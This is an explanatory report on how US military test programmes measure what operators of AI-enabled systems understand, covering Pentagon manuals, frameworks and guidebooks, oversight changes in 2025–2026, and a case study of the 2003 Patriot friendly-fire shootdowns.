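# Testing what operators of military AI understand: mental models, awareness of system limits and situational awareness

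## What is tested, who tests it, and what the three terms mean

Military AI testing covers both machines and the people who use them. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) defines an AI-enabled system as any equipment or software that operates "in whole or in part" with AI, which includes both a self-piloting drone and a program that sorts photographs for an analyst. Testers judge such a system as a whole, because a model may label stored images almost perfectly and still cause harm on a mission if the operator (the service member who uses the system) misunderstands what a label means.

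Operators need a mental model, which is a working idea of how the system behaves; boundary awareness, a sense of where it stops performing acceptably; and situational awareness, a grasp of what is going on around them at the moment. A 2024 Pentagon framework defines these terms. Testers are supposed to find out whether operators have all three before a force fields the system. How likely they are to find out depends a good deal on which kind of test they run and how early they run it.

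### Developmental and operational tests

Contractors and government teams run developmental tests while engineers are still working on a system, to find faults and check the design against its specifications. Operational tests come later and are meant to show whether typical service members can carry out realistic missions with the system. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the US Congress's auditors, places developmental tests before initial production and operational tests before full-rate production. The Pentagon also runs live-fire tests, which concern how well a system survives attack and destroys its targets and have little to do with what operators know.

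The two main kinds of test, developmental and operational, involve different people. Engineers and specialist test crews, who know the system well, often take part in developmental tests. Operational tests use ordinary crews with ordinary training, so misunderstandings are more likely to surface there. By then, however, the design is largely set and changes cost more. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) tells test teams to look at human-machine teaming and trust during development, to avoid costly rework.

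For decades the Air Force kept developmental and operational testing strictly separate. A system that failed developmental testing went back to the engineers. One that passed went on to operational testing and, if it passed again, to the units. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), written by an expert committee that advised the Air Force, concluded that this sequence had worked well for aircraft for some 70 years but fails for AI, because developers retrain AI models repeatedly as conditions change. The U.S. Army's test command takes a similar view. Its *ATEC Continuous Evaluation Campaign* describes the old sequence of contractor, developmental and operational tests as too slow, with little feedback before the final report.

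Ending the strict sequence would in principle let operators take part in testing earlier. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* that users should take part throughout a system's life, and that older methods of human-factors testing need adapting to systems that require monitoring after deployment. But GAO found that the US rules for the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending largely leave out early involvement of testers and continuing feedback from users.

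### Who does the testing

A programme office manages the purchase of each system and draws up its test and evaluation strategy (called a "test and evaluation master plan" in many programmes). According to DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from the Pentagon's school for acquisition staff, the document must set out the objectives and metrics of each kind of test, the criteria for starting and finishing each phase, the data to collect and the source of funding. If the strategy doesn't include a measure of operators' understanding, probably nobody will reserve the crews, simulator hours or scoring staff needed to obtain one.

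The services' test organisations carry out most of the government's tests. The Army Test and Evaluation Command handles both developmental and operational tests, while the Air Force divides them between two centres. The Navy has a single independent command for operational tests, the Operational Test and Evaluation Force. In June 2026 its departing director, Robin Locksley, described the command's vision as to "prevent discovery in combat" (DVIDS, *Operational Test and Evaluation Force hold Change of Office Ceremony*).

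Independence matters in testing because programme offices want their systems to succeed, and GAO notes that acquisition staff regularly make optimistic assumptions about how a system will perform in tests. Two Pentagon offices therefore oversee the services. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering sets policy for developmental tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the operational test plans of major programmes and judges whether the tests were adequate. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Director's office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

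### Human-systems integration

Questions about what operators understand belong to human-systems integration, the practice of designing, developing and sustaining technology so that people can use it effectively, efficiently and safely. The US Army was among the first to make it routine, with its 1986 programme MANPRINT (Manpower and Personnel Integration). According to *Human Systems Integration* in SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers, most projects before then put the technology first and relied on training to make up for awkward designs.

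The Department of War (the name the Department of Defense adopted in 2025) lists seven domains on its *Human Systems Integration* page. Display design falls under just one of them, human factors engineering, which fits equipment to human abilities. The others are manpower (how many people a system needs), personnel (what aptitudes they must have), training, health and safety at work, protection and survival under attack, and the conditions in which crews live. To see why the others matter, suppose that an army unit watches roads with drones, and that software labels each vehicle in the video as a tank, a truck, a rocket launcher or one of nine other types. An analyst who has to watch six video feeds at once may know that the labels are unreliable in snow but have no time to notice that it is snowing. A better screen might help a little, but increasing manpower by adding a second analyst would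 help more.

A system that does well in technical tests can also fail because of the setting in which it is used. The National Academies' *HSI Processes and Measures of Human-AI Team Collaboration and Performance* (2022) describes a deep-learning program for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about as accurate as human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. The reasons had to do with the clinics and the people in them, and researchers discovered them only by going there. A military test that scores only the model would miss the same sort of problem.

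### Three kinds of knowledge

A mental model is the operator's working idea of how a system behaves. The operator uses it to infer the system's state and predict what it will do. The psychologist Kenneth Craik wrote in 1943 that people think with "small-scale models" of reality, and Philip Johnson-Laird developed the idea into a theory in the early 1980s. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review of this research, stresses that such models are simplifications, with gaps and shortcuts, and that people can get good results from a wrong one. Its example comes from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, who observed people pressing a calculator's "clear" key many more times than necessary, a harmless habit based on a mistaken idea of the machine.

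The most important fact about the drone unit's software is that it always returns its best guess. It compares whatever is in view with the twelve types its developers trained it on and displays the name of the closest. It cannot return "unknown". An operator who knows this can predict that when a combine harvester drives into view, the screen will show the name of some military vehicle. An operator who expects the software to behave like a human spotter, who would keep quiet or express doubt, will take the label as a sign that the software recognised something.

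Boundary awareness is the operator's knowledge of the system's performance envelope, the range of conditions in which it works acceptably, and of the conditions in which nobody is sure whether it will. The word "envelope" comes from aviation, where it means the speeds, altitudes and loads at which an aircraft can fly safely. The concern with what happens at the edge of the envelope owes much to resilience engineering, which studies how people and machines cope with conditions their designers did not plan for. David Woods and Erik Hollnagel helped found the field. Drawing on this field, the National Academies called on developers to make the limits of an AI's competence clear to its users.

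Suppose that the vehicle software is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 60% of the time over snow, and that nobody has tried it in smoke. Boundary awareness means knowing both rates and knowing that the software's accuracy in smoke is unknown. An operator who knows only that the software always gives its best guess can work out that errors will occur and will look just like correct answers, but needs test results or long experience to learn that errors are more common in snow. Conversely, a colleague may have learned from a briefing card to distrust the labels in snow but still believe that the software gives no label when its confidence is low. The label on a harvester will then mislead that colleague on a clear day. Strictly speaking, a harvester is also outside the envelope, and a longer card could have listed it. But no card can list every object that might turn up on a road,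 and a sound mental model helps with those it leaves out.

Situational awareness means perceiving what matters in the current situation, understanding it and projecting what comes next. The engineer Mica Endsley developed the concept, and much of the early research on it concerned air combat and military command. For the operator of an AI-enabled system, the situation includes the AI's own state as well as the road and the weather. An operator may know about the best guess and about snow, and be able to pass any written examination on the software. But suppose a snow shower has just reached the road, and the video from one drone froze twenty seconds ago. If the operator has noticed neither, the label on the screen will mislead them as badly as it would a novice.

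The first two kinds of knowledge concern lasting properties of the system. What an operator knows about best guesses and snow stays true from one mission to the next, until someone changes the software. Situational awareness concerns the present moment and can be out of date within seconds. An operator can therefore know the system well but lose track of the situation, or can follow every vehicle on the road while misunderstanding the software that labels them.

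The three kinds of knowledge are separate, but each depends on the others. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* describes situational awareness as the product of working memory, access to information and the mental models that people need to draw inferences from it. When snow appears on a video feed, operators must already know that snow is a weak spot to understand that the labels have just become less reliable. To foresee that the next unfamiliar vehicle will also receive a confident name, they must know that the software gives its best guess. In turn, operators who notice an odd label during a mission may revise their idea of how the software works. Researchers disagree about whether mental models change gradually or in spurts, when a better model replaces the old one.

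### Calibrated trust

All this knowledge matters because it determines how much the operator relies on the system. Trust is calibrated when that reliance matches how well the system performs in the current conditions. More trust is not always better, and trust that is right on average can still be too high in some conditions and too low in all the others.

With the invented figures, for example, if half the missions take place in clear weather and half over snow, the software is right about 78 times in 100 overall. An operator who acts on 78 labels in every 100, whatever the weather, matches that average but rejects many good labels in clear weather and accepts many bad ones over snow. Good calibration would mean acting on nearly every label in clear weather and checking each one against the video when there is snow. To do that, the operator has to know that snow makes the software less reliable,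 notice the snow, and understand that a firm-looking label doesn't mean the software is certain. An order to "trust the system" would increase reliance in both conditions, so the operator would accept even more bad labels over snow.

However, knowledge does not guarantee calibrated trust. An operator may understand the software and the situation perfectly and still accept a doubtful label because they have ten seconds to decide. The National Academies specifically warn that people are prone to biased decisions under time pressure, which is common in military work.

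### Why AI makes all three harder

Crews have to learn the limits of aircraft and radars too, but engineers can calculate from physics roughly how far away a radar will detect an object of a given size, and pilots can look up a wing's stall speed in a manual. The National Academies observe that earlier decision-support software did not always perform well, but it behaved the same way every time it received the same input, so people could work out when it would be useful.

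Machine learning removes much of this support. The model learns its own procedure for recognising a tank from a large number of examples, instead of following one that developers wrote. A computer-vision model can have hundreds of millions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and according to the Department of Defense guidebook, these generally have no straightforward meaning. So nobody can give the operator a short, accurate explanation of why the software called one vehicle a launcher and the next a truck. The operator has to build a mental model largely by watching what the software does.

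Boundary awareness suffers for a related reason. Small changes in the input can alter a model's output, and the guidebook warns that testers cannot safely generalise from the tests they have run. A system that performs well in light snow and in deep snow may still fail in slush. Testers therefore have incomplete knowledge of the system's limits, and operators can hardly know more, which is why the definition of boundary awareness includes knowing where the uncertainty lies.

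The envelope also changes. Engineers call it drift when the world changes and the patterns a model learned no longer fit, for instance when a force takes an image-recognition system to a region with different vehicles and terrain. The National Academies committee on Air Force testing considered it certain that models in the field will meet conditions absent from their training data. Retraining is the usual remedy, but a new version may fail in situations that the old one handled. An operator's understanding of the software may therefore become outdated even though the interface stays the same.

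Situational awareness is harder to maintain when a failing model gives no sign of failing, as may happen. A pilot can often feel an aircraft begin to shake before it stalls, but the vehicle software labels a snow-covered harvester "rocket launcher" in the same typeface that it uses for a real launcher in sunshine. The National Academies warn that the human members of the team have to watch for such errors and for enemy attempts to deceive the model with altered inputs. This leaves an operator less time to watch the road.

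## What Pentagon guidance asks testers to measure

Since 2024 the Pentagon has published a good deal of advice on testing what operators know about an AI-enabled system. The advice describes measures, but programmes don't have to use them. The Pentagon has also published one binding text, DoD Manual 5000.101, which covers part of the same subject. It requires testers to examine operators' understanding, but sets out no method for doing so and no standard for how much understanding is enough.

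### The 2024 framework

Most of the advice comes from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which coordinates the Pentagon's work on AI. In May 2024 it announced four frameworks for planning tests (CDAO, 2024). They cover the AI model, its integration into a larger system, tests under realistic mission conditions, and human-systems integration. The human-systems integration framework, dated April 2024, is the one that concerns operators. It is for people who write or review a programme's test and evaluation strategy.

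The framework arranges 13 concepts by the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop, Air Force colonel John Boyd's description of combat decision-making. Mental models, boundary awareness and situational awareness belong to the observe-and-orient phase, along with three aspects of information quality and the system's ability to explain itself. Trust, workload and emergence (unplanned behaviour that arises when people and machines interact) belong to the decision phase. The action phase covers the division of tasks between human and machine, usability and training quality.

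For each concept, CDAO recommends what the test strategy should commit to and lists current ways to measure the concept, including behavioural tests, surveys and interviews. The Department of Defense summarised these recommendations in its February 2025 guidebook on developmental tests. The table gives these recommendations for the three kinds of knowledge and illustrates each type of measure using the drone unit and its vehicle-labelling software.

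| Kind of knowledge | What the test strategy should commit to | Behavioural test (illustration) | Survey item (illustration) | Interview question (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental model | Assess what operators' mental models contain and how well they predict the system's behaviour | Show a combine harvester and ask what label will appear | "I can tell in advance what the software will do" | "How does the software choose a label?" |
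| Boundary awareness | Evaluate what operators know about the system's limitations | Show clips in different weather and ask which labels need checking | "I know when the labels are unreliable" | "When would you ignore a label?" |
| Situational awareness | Use measures of awareness of the environment that go beyond self-report, but make no commitment without adequate resources | Pause the exercise and ask which video feeds have frozen | "I knew what was happening on every road" | "What did you notice in the minute before the snow began?" |

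The recommendation on mental models combines two tasks that can give different results. An analyst who has seen the software label tractors as trucks may correctly predict that a harvester will get a military label too, without realising that the software cannot return "unknown". This analyst would get full marks on a prediction test. An interview might reveal the misunderstanding, but interviews take time and are hard to score consistently. A standard questionnaire would be quicker, but according to the framework, no existing scale for mental models suits military testing. Each test team therefore has to write its own questions, which makes scores from different programmes hard to compare.

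Surveys have a different weakness in measuring situational awareness, because they capture only how aware operators think they are. An analyst who fails to notice a frozen feed has no reason to report a problem, and may give a higher rating than a colleague who noticed it and worried about what else was wrong. CDAO therefore asks for more than self-report. Testers have to compare operators' answers with a record of what happened, which requires someone to make the record and, usually, a simulator or an instrumented range.

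The guidance warns about resources because of that cost. The warning is partly sensible, since an unfunded promise to measure situational awareness tends to produce only a short questionnaire presented as something more. But it also gives a programme office an official reason to leave situational awareness out of the strategy. The guidance attaches no such condition to its recommendations for the other two kinds of knowledge.

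Several of the other ten concepts affect how far anyone can rely on the results. CDAO wants testers to judge training by testing representative service members. It warns against using engineers, contractors or "golden" (hand-picked) crews instead, because their scores would be a poor guide to how a newly trained analyst would perform. Under the framework, testers should also check whether operators can understand the information on their screens during realistic spikes in workload, such as when one analyst has six feeds running.

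The gaps extend beyond mental models. CDAO notes that several concepts need new survey scales and that there are no ready-made measures for emergence or AI explanations.

### What the manual requires

Pentagon organisations must follow the department's directives, instructions and manuals, but its frameworks and guidebooks are advisory. DoD Manual 5000.101, which the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation issued in December 2024, is therefore the text with the most force. It applies to operational and live-fire tests, and its procedures use the word "must".

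Paragraph 3.3 of the Department of Defense manual lists what the services' operational test agencies must evaluate when they judge whether an AI-enabled system is effective and suitable. For human-machine integration, they must examine how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions across its operating envelope, "including when the system exits the expected performance envelope". They must also examine whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm to the mission, and whether the instructions users receive are good enough.

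For the vehicle software, a test team would have to find out what analysts expect to see when smoke covers the road, and what they do when the label on one vehicle flips from "truck" to "rocket launcher" and back. The team could not learn either from the model's accuracy score, even a high one.

The item on prediction draws on both mental models and boundary awareness. That is realistic, but testers cannot tell from a single score which of the two is missing, and the remedies differ. A line on a briefing card can tell analysts that the labels are unreliable in snow, but analysts who misunderstand how the software works need a better explanation or a different display.

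Paragraph 3.3 does not mention situational awareness. The nearest item, on unexpected behaviour, covers the AI's own state but not the rest of the situation. A test team could therefore meet the requirement as written without checking whether analysts had noticed, for example, a snow shower. But the manual's list is open-ended, so a team may add situational awareness.

The manual's wording on trust is also weaker than CDAO's. Testers have to evaluate "the existence of confidence" between the user and the system, including the user's ability to interpret its decisions. CDAO asks them to compare trust with performance across operating conditions. Taken literally, the manual's phrase would count analysts' confidence in the software's favour even if 40% of its labels were wrong. The manual also uses "workload" to mean the amount of work the system can handle, while CDAO's framework uses it to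 mean how much the human has to do.

### No method and no pass mark

The manual gives test agencies little help in measuring any of this. It calls in general terms for "quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of human operators". Every test strategy must contain a plan for evaluating human-machine teaming, but the programme decides what goes into it. The manual makes CDAO responsible for issuing guidance on testing methods, so a conscientious test team would probably turn to the 2024 framework, although paragraph 3.3 does not require this.

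There is also no pass mark. Test agencies must define criteria for an adequate test, but the manual's two examples are how closely the test images match the battlefield and how far they differ from the training images. Neither deals with people, such as how many operators to question or how many of their predictions should be right.

Leaving such figures out is defensible. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends that policy should generally specify outcomes and processes instead of particular metrics, because metrics go out of date as technology changes and people start working towards the metric itself. It cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the manual required operators to predict 80% of a system's actions correctly, a programme could reach that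 figure by asking mostly about easy cases, such as trucks in sunshine. The same figure might also be ample for software that sorts archive photographs but far too low for a weapon.

This is a good objection to one pass mark for every system, but a much weaker one to requiring each programme to set its own mark, and the conditions in which operators must reach it, before the test. Paragraph 3.3 does not require programmes to do this for the items on human-machine integration. Without a standard set in advance, a programme office that wants approval can describe almost any result as acceptable.

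The manual is more useful on what testers need to know about the AI before they can score anyone's answers. Test agencies have to keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see. It must represent realistic operations and include examples unlike those in the training data. Every strategy must also include "model cards", short documents that set out what a model can do and where it falls short. For example, if the vehicle software is right 60% of the time over snow in the independent data, testers can ask analysts how often they expect it to be right and compare their answers with that figure.

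### What the manual excludes

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answer. The vehicle software uses this method. The manual does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to choose a series of actions. It also excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and "other advanced types of AI". The reason given is that test procedures for these technologies are not yet mature, and the manual includes a promise of an update when they are.

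The excluded systems must still undergo operational testing, because the manual's parent document, DoD Instruction 5000.98, sets general rules for all operational tests. The exclusion removes only the specific duty to examine whether users can predict the system and notice when it misbehaves. Yet operators probably find these systems harder to predict than a program that picks one of twelve labels. A text generator can give two different answers to the same question, and a drone that has learned to manoeuvre on its own may do something that no instructor showed it. The exclusion became important in practice during the 2026 Iran campaign.

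The manual is not entirely consistent on this point. Test plans must allow for conditions that push a system outside its expected bounds, and one of the manual's examples is hallucination, a fault typical of generative AI. The glossary defines hallucination as nonsensical or unfaithful generated content.

### The 2025 guidebooks

Two guidebooks extend the advice to developmental tests. The Department of Defense guidebook of February 2025 covers AI-enabled systems in general. On operators' knowledge, it mainly refers developmental testers to CDAO's 13 recommendations. It also advises them to put systems in front of operational users early and often.

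It also describes what a programme should expect at the review that decides whether a system is ready for operational testing. Because ordinary service members are about to use the system, safety authorities will probably want evidence that these users can identify unintended behaviour and promptly stop it. They may also want evidence of "complete understanding" of how the force means to employ the system. Read literally, that is a higher standard than anything in the manual, but it comes with no way to show that it has been met. A programme that has used only engineers and specialist crews in developmental tests will reach the review with no evidence about ordinary service members.

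The February guidebook also recommends that test strategies consider evaluating operators again once the system is in service, because operators often become less engaged with their work as AI takes over tasks. Training should keep up with changes in the AI's behaviour.

The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook covers autonomous systems, which act physically in the world with little or no human control. It treats teaming between people and these systems as an unsolved problem for testers, and describes the Pentagon's measures for it as neither comprehensive nor mature. But it states firmly that questionnaires about users' impressions are not enough. For situational awareness, it recommends established measures of perception, comprehension and projection, the three elements of Endsley's definition. It also warns that checking whether these measures work takes significant investment,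 specialised staff and infrastructure, which supports CDAO's caution about resources.

Testers' focus should depend on the human's role. If a person must approve each action, the guidebook tells testers to focus on the interface and whether it supports an informed decision. If a person only supervises and steps in when something goes wrong, testers should check whether the system raises an alert and whether the supervisor responds effectively. A supervisor may go hours without using their mental model of the system, then rely on it heavily for a few seconds.

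The guidebook also describes a way to find a system's limits. Testers run a simulation many times while a search program looks for conditions in which the output changes sharply. For the vehicle software, the program might deepen the simulated snow step by step until the labels began to change. This can save a lot of work because an autonomous system may face billions or trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, traffic and enemy action. But the search depends on a realistic simulation, and it shows only where the system's limits are. To measure boundary awareness, testers still have to ask operators where they think the limits are and compare their answers with the search results.

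The September guidebook excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act". The vehicle software is one of these, so only the February guidebook applies to it. None of the three documents covers a chat assistant that summarises intelligence reports. The manual excludes it as generative AI, the February guidebook leaves generative AI to a future release, and the September guidebook excludes it because it does not physically act.

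### Britain, NATO and the REAIM blueprint

Britain's Ministry of Defence made "understanding" one of its five ethical principles for AI in 2022. The principle requires relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI-enabled systems and their outputs, and designers to build in the means to achieve it. NATO's 2021 principles of responsible use call for AI applications to be appropriately understandable and transparent.

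The British wording is closer than NATO's to the American manual because it concerns what people understand. NATO's wording describes a property of the software, and operators can misunderstand a system that would be clear to someone with time to study it. Neither principle includes a test procedure, so the American framework goes further than both on how to measure understanding.

The *Blueprint for Action*, an international text from the 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), is even more general. As Helmer and colleagues summarise it, military AI should be ethical and human-centric, and humans must remain responsible and accountable for its use and effects. They argue that rigorous testing would help make such oversight effective. Operators' knowledge matters here because it is hard to hold an analyst responsible for acting on a label if nobody checked that the analyst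 knew what it meant.

### The texts in 2026

The Pentagon appears to have left all of these American texts in place in 2026. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which has entries up to April 2026, lists both the February 2025 guidebook and Instruction 5000.98 and doesn't indicate that either has lapsed. A later Department of War instruction on testing cyber capabilities still cites 5000.98 as a rule to follow. CDAO's announcement of the 2024 frameworks was still on its site in July 2026.

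The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a binding manual on one type of developmental test, took effect in February. So the Pentagon is evidently willing to turn such advice into procedure when it considers the matter important enough. Specific guidance on developmental tests of AI is still only in guidebooks.

In a strategy of January 2026, the Department of War (2026) refocused CDAO on speeding up AI work, starting with seven projects. One of them, Swarm Forge, is a competition to find and scale up new ways of fighting with and against AI. In June President Donald Trump replaced earlier guidance on AI in national security with a memorandum that also emphasises speed. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the memorandum does include "assurance", meaning that systems should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.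 These are properties of the machine, and an operator can fully control a system that they misunderstand.

Enforcement of the manual has probably weakened too. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation lost most of its staff and its oversight of 90 programmes, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Director reviews requests to depart from the manual's procedures for programmes on the oversight list. Programmes that leave the list must still follow the manual, but they no longer face that review. In July the office also took 25 years of unclassified annual reports off its public website, saying adversaries could use AI to piece together weaknesses from them. Outsiders will find it harder to learn whether a given test measured operators' understanding.

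There is some recent evidence on how programmes treat advice. In October 2026 GAO published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. It concerned six tenets of responsible AI from a 2021 memo, which cover far more than what operators know. WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, but four officials said their project's requirements did not align with them. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the document was "a memo" and "not a department instruction". The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. Still, if teams treat a memo from the Pentagon's leadership this loosely, they are unlikely to follow a framework from CDAO more closely.

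A binding rule does not guarantee compliance either. The manual requires every programme it covers to include a monitoring plan in its test strategy, but three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that GAO made 13 recommendations in December 2025, including one that the services revise their policies to require continuous input from a system's future users. The Navy refused to add this requirement to its test policy, arguing that programmes already had to consult fleet operators when they defined mission tasks and measures. GAO stood by the recommendation. Consulting operators about what to measure is useful, but it does not measure what they understand.

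## The Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating the Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot's computer followed rules written by engineers rather than learned from examples. But like the operators of many AI-enabled systems, its crews watched a computer identify objects and had to decide quickly whether to accept the result. Testers had known for years that Patriot could mistake friendly aircraft for targets, but little of that knowledge reached the crews.

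### How Patriot identifies a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station. The control station is a cabin on a truck where two soldiers sit at screens. The radar follows objects in the air. The computer classifies each track (the path of one object) by its flight profile and other features, including whether the object answers an electronic request to identify itself. The crew sees the classification as a symbol, such as the one for a ballistic missile. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries.

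Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air defence, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley considers that logic too "brittle" for the crowded airspace lower down, meaning it could not reliably handle ambiguous cases. The Army at first told units not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which left too little time for people to control each step, and the Army came to rely on it afterwards.

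In 2003, Patriot's task was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, Patriot units had no assigned role against aircraft. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

### The Tornado

Early on 23 March, local time, two Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. As the second Tornado began its descent, a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol appeared on their screen indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification request and received no reply. The crew believed they were under attack and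 fired, and their missile hit the second Tornado at about 18,000 feet.

The board found that the crew had about one minute to decide, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The difference matters because the board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew could have waited a little if they had a minute, but hardly if they had only ten seconds. The board's figure is probably more reliable, because the board was investigating this event and had the witness statements. Hawley's team had read the American inquiry documents, but he mentions his figure only in passing, in a discussion of ballistic missiles.

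### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby. Patriot could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Hawley believes commanders wanted a second look before any launch.

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk when a Patriot battery reported an incoming missile. The battalion command post also recorded a missile track. A second battery, nearer the front, then detected what its crew took to be the same missile and concluded that they were its target. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that these matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident". In *Blue On Blue* (2004), Riggs, a television reporter who had accompanied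 the battalion, draws on unnamed Army sources and writes that the screen displayed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery itself.

In Hawley's account, the officer directing the battle at the command post then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". The officer wanted only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The Washington Post, summarising Central Command's findings, reports instead that the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. The officer was wrong about the target in both accounts, but in Hawley's the officer also misunderstood what Patriot would do next.

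The accounts also differ on the target. Central Command concluded that the operators mistook White's aircraft for a missile. According to Hawley, radar interference had produced a track of a missile that did not exist, and the interceptor's own seeker found the F/A-18 while searching for it. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, which would make either version hard to confirm.

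About 100 miles to the south, another Patriot crew saw the symbol for White's flight leader change from "unknown" to a ballistic missile. According to Riggs, they had orders to launch, but because they were further from the front, they had time to examine the flight data first. They held their fire. Operators could press a button to display a track's speed, which would have distinguished an aircraft from a missile.

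### What the crews misunderstood

The crews probably believed that Patriot classified tracks more reliably than it did. The symbol for an anti-radiation missile meant only that a track met certain criteria, which were very broad because engineers had written them to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. A Tornado descending towards its base met them. A crew that understood this could have predicted that a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder (the device that answers identification requests) might appear as a missile when it came in to land. Hawley writes that the Army let users go on believing that Patriot would not confuse aircraft with such missiles. Nobody appears to have tested the crews' mental models before the war, so the evidence comes from their training, interviews and their actions.

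The order to ready the launchers is harder to classify. If the officer did not know that a launcher in automatic mode would fire as soon as it was ready, the officer's mental model was wrong. If the officer knew this but had lost track of which mode the batteries were in, the officer lacked situational awareness. Hawley leaves both possibilities open. Trainers could address the first problem by explaining the modes better, and engineers could address the second by making the current mode more obvious on the screen.

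The record on boundary awareness is mixed. Some crews had learned about false missile tracks from experience. Before the invasion, Riggs watched soldiers in Kuwait prepare to engage an apparent ballistic missile until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" The target was a Navy F/A-18. The soldiers tried to work out how to tell false tracks from real ones, but Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks for practice. A battery in Jordan had encountered the same problem earlier, but according to an internal Army document that Riggs quotes, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

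These soldiers therefore knew that false missiles occurred, but not under what conditions or how to recognise them. Riggs's sources said that the symbol on 2 April looked unlike any false track the crew had seen. The next day, the same battery's screen displayed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The crew had lost contact with the command post and had authority to fire, but they no longer trusted the display and did not fire.

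Operators also needed some idea of how many missile symbols were likely to be false. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles amid about 41,000 coalition flights. If Patriot had misclassified just one flight in 10,000, it would have displayed about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of the missile symbols would have been wrong. Riggs reports that there were in fact hundreds of false tracks, though CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* adds that the computers usually corrected themselves.

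The crews' situational awareness was poor partly because they had little information. The battery that shot down the Tornado was still waiting for its communications equipment to arrive from the United States and could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. Training had also weakened the crews' awareness. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army lessons-learned briefing found that officers controlling Patriot fire had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to follow everything else in the air had "atrophied".

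The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reported that no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, so any aircraft on the screen was almost certainly friendly. But the soldiers thought they were looking at a missile, so a fuller picture of the airspace would have helped only if they had doubted the symbol that marked it as one.

### What earlier tests had found

Signs of Patriot's friendly-fire problem had appeared about a decade before the shootdowns. CBS News cites a 1996 Pentagon report that described "very high 'fratricide' levels" in tests in the early 1990s. Fratricide is the military term for killing one's own side. CBS also reports that the military confirmed friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one case, Patriot would have destroyed four F-16s flying in formation if the missiles had been real. In *Patriot Scorecard Mixed;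 PAC-3 Use Limited*, Boese quotes a US Joint Forces Command spokesperson who confirmed that Patriot had targeted friendly aircraft twice in March 2000 and that simulated engagements of friendly forces had happened again in April 2002.

These reports show that the error was familiar, but they do not give its frequency and leave some of its causes unclear. The Defense Science Board reported that the identification equipment had also performed poorly in many exercises, so some of the simulated shootdowns may have resulted from silent transponders rather than the classification rules. But Hawley, who reviewed two decades of test reports, found that Patriot's automated logic had misclassified tracks in a series of operational tests.

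Hawley also found that engineers did not fully address the problem in software upgrades, and that information about it was not included in operators' training, tactics or standard procedures. He allows that some users may have been told, but if so, they took little effective action. The Army assumed that operators would make up for Patriot's known weakness in classifying tracks, but no test checked whether they could.

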